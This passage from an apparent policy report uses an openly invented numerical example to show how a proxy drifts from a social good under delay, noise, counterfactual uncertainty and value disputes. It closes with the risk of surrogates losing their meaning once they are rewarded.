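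In the formula, verification also depends mainly on waiting and expertise. Neither waiting nor expertise shows what would have happened otherwise or settles what counts as a good life. The measurability gap could therefore close while some measures still differed from the goods they are meant to track.

### A gap that grows by two units a month

This example and its numbers were invented for this report. Suppose optimization widens the gap between a proxy and a social good by 2 units a month, and people close the gap completely as soon as they can see it.

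| Difficulty | What people can see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Effects appear after 24 months | The gap reaches 48 |
| Delay, with a surrogate | Effects appear after 3 months | The gap reaches 6 |
| Diffuseness | Noise hides any gap below 10 | The gap reaches 10 |
| Counterfactuality | Nobody observes the comparison | People know only an interval |
| Contestedness | Everyone has the same facts | One party sees 12 too little, the other 3 too much |

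The speed of drift makes a big difference under delay. If AI doubles it, the gap reaches 96 without the surrogate and 12 with it. Under diffuseness, the gap still reaches only 10, but it does so in two and a half months instead of five. Sampling four times as many people would halve that limit to 5. But the limit applies to each good separately, so twenty goods could each be 9 units down without anyone noticing.

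Difficulties can also combine. If noise hides gaps below 10 and effects take 24 months to appear, people notice the problem after 29 months, when the gap is 58. With the surrogate, they notice after 8 months, when the gap is 16.

For counterfactuality, suppose researchers can estimate the gap only to within 30 units. After a year the true gap is 24, but they know only that it lies between −6 and 54, so anyone who profits from the proxy can still deny there is a problem. After 15 months the interval no longer includes zero. However, if the places used for comparison grow less alike over time, the uncertainty may grow by 2 units a month or more. The interval then never excludes zero, and the gap can grow indefinitely.

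The value dispute works differently, because neither party has overlooked anything. The first party wants 12 more units of the good and the second wants 3 fewer. Adding 12 would leave the second with 15 too many, and adding 4.5 would leave each of them 7.5 units from what it wants. But if the good keeps falling by 2 units a month, after two months both will think there is too little of it, and they can agree to raise it. The dispute is therefore less of an obstacle to stopping a steep decline than to choosing a target.

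The model leaves out a lot. Real gaps may grow faster or slower over time, and some level off. Correcting them takes time and money, and people may leave a gap open even when they can see it. Finding the gap at 48 is also too late if the good collapses at 40.

The most important omission is reactivity. The surrogate may stop tracking the good if people or machines are rewarded for raising it, as the reading test did once the town paid tutors for passes. The real gap then grows to 48 before the late results arrive, while the surrogate shows no gap. An audit could reveal the problem sooner.
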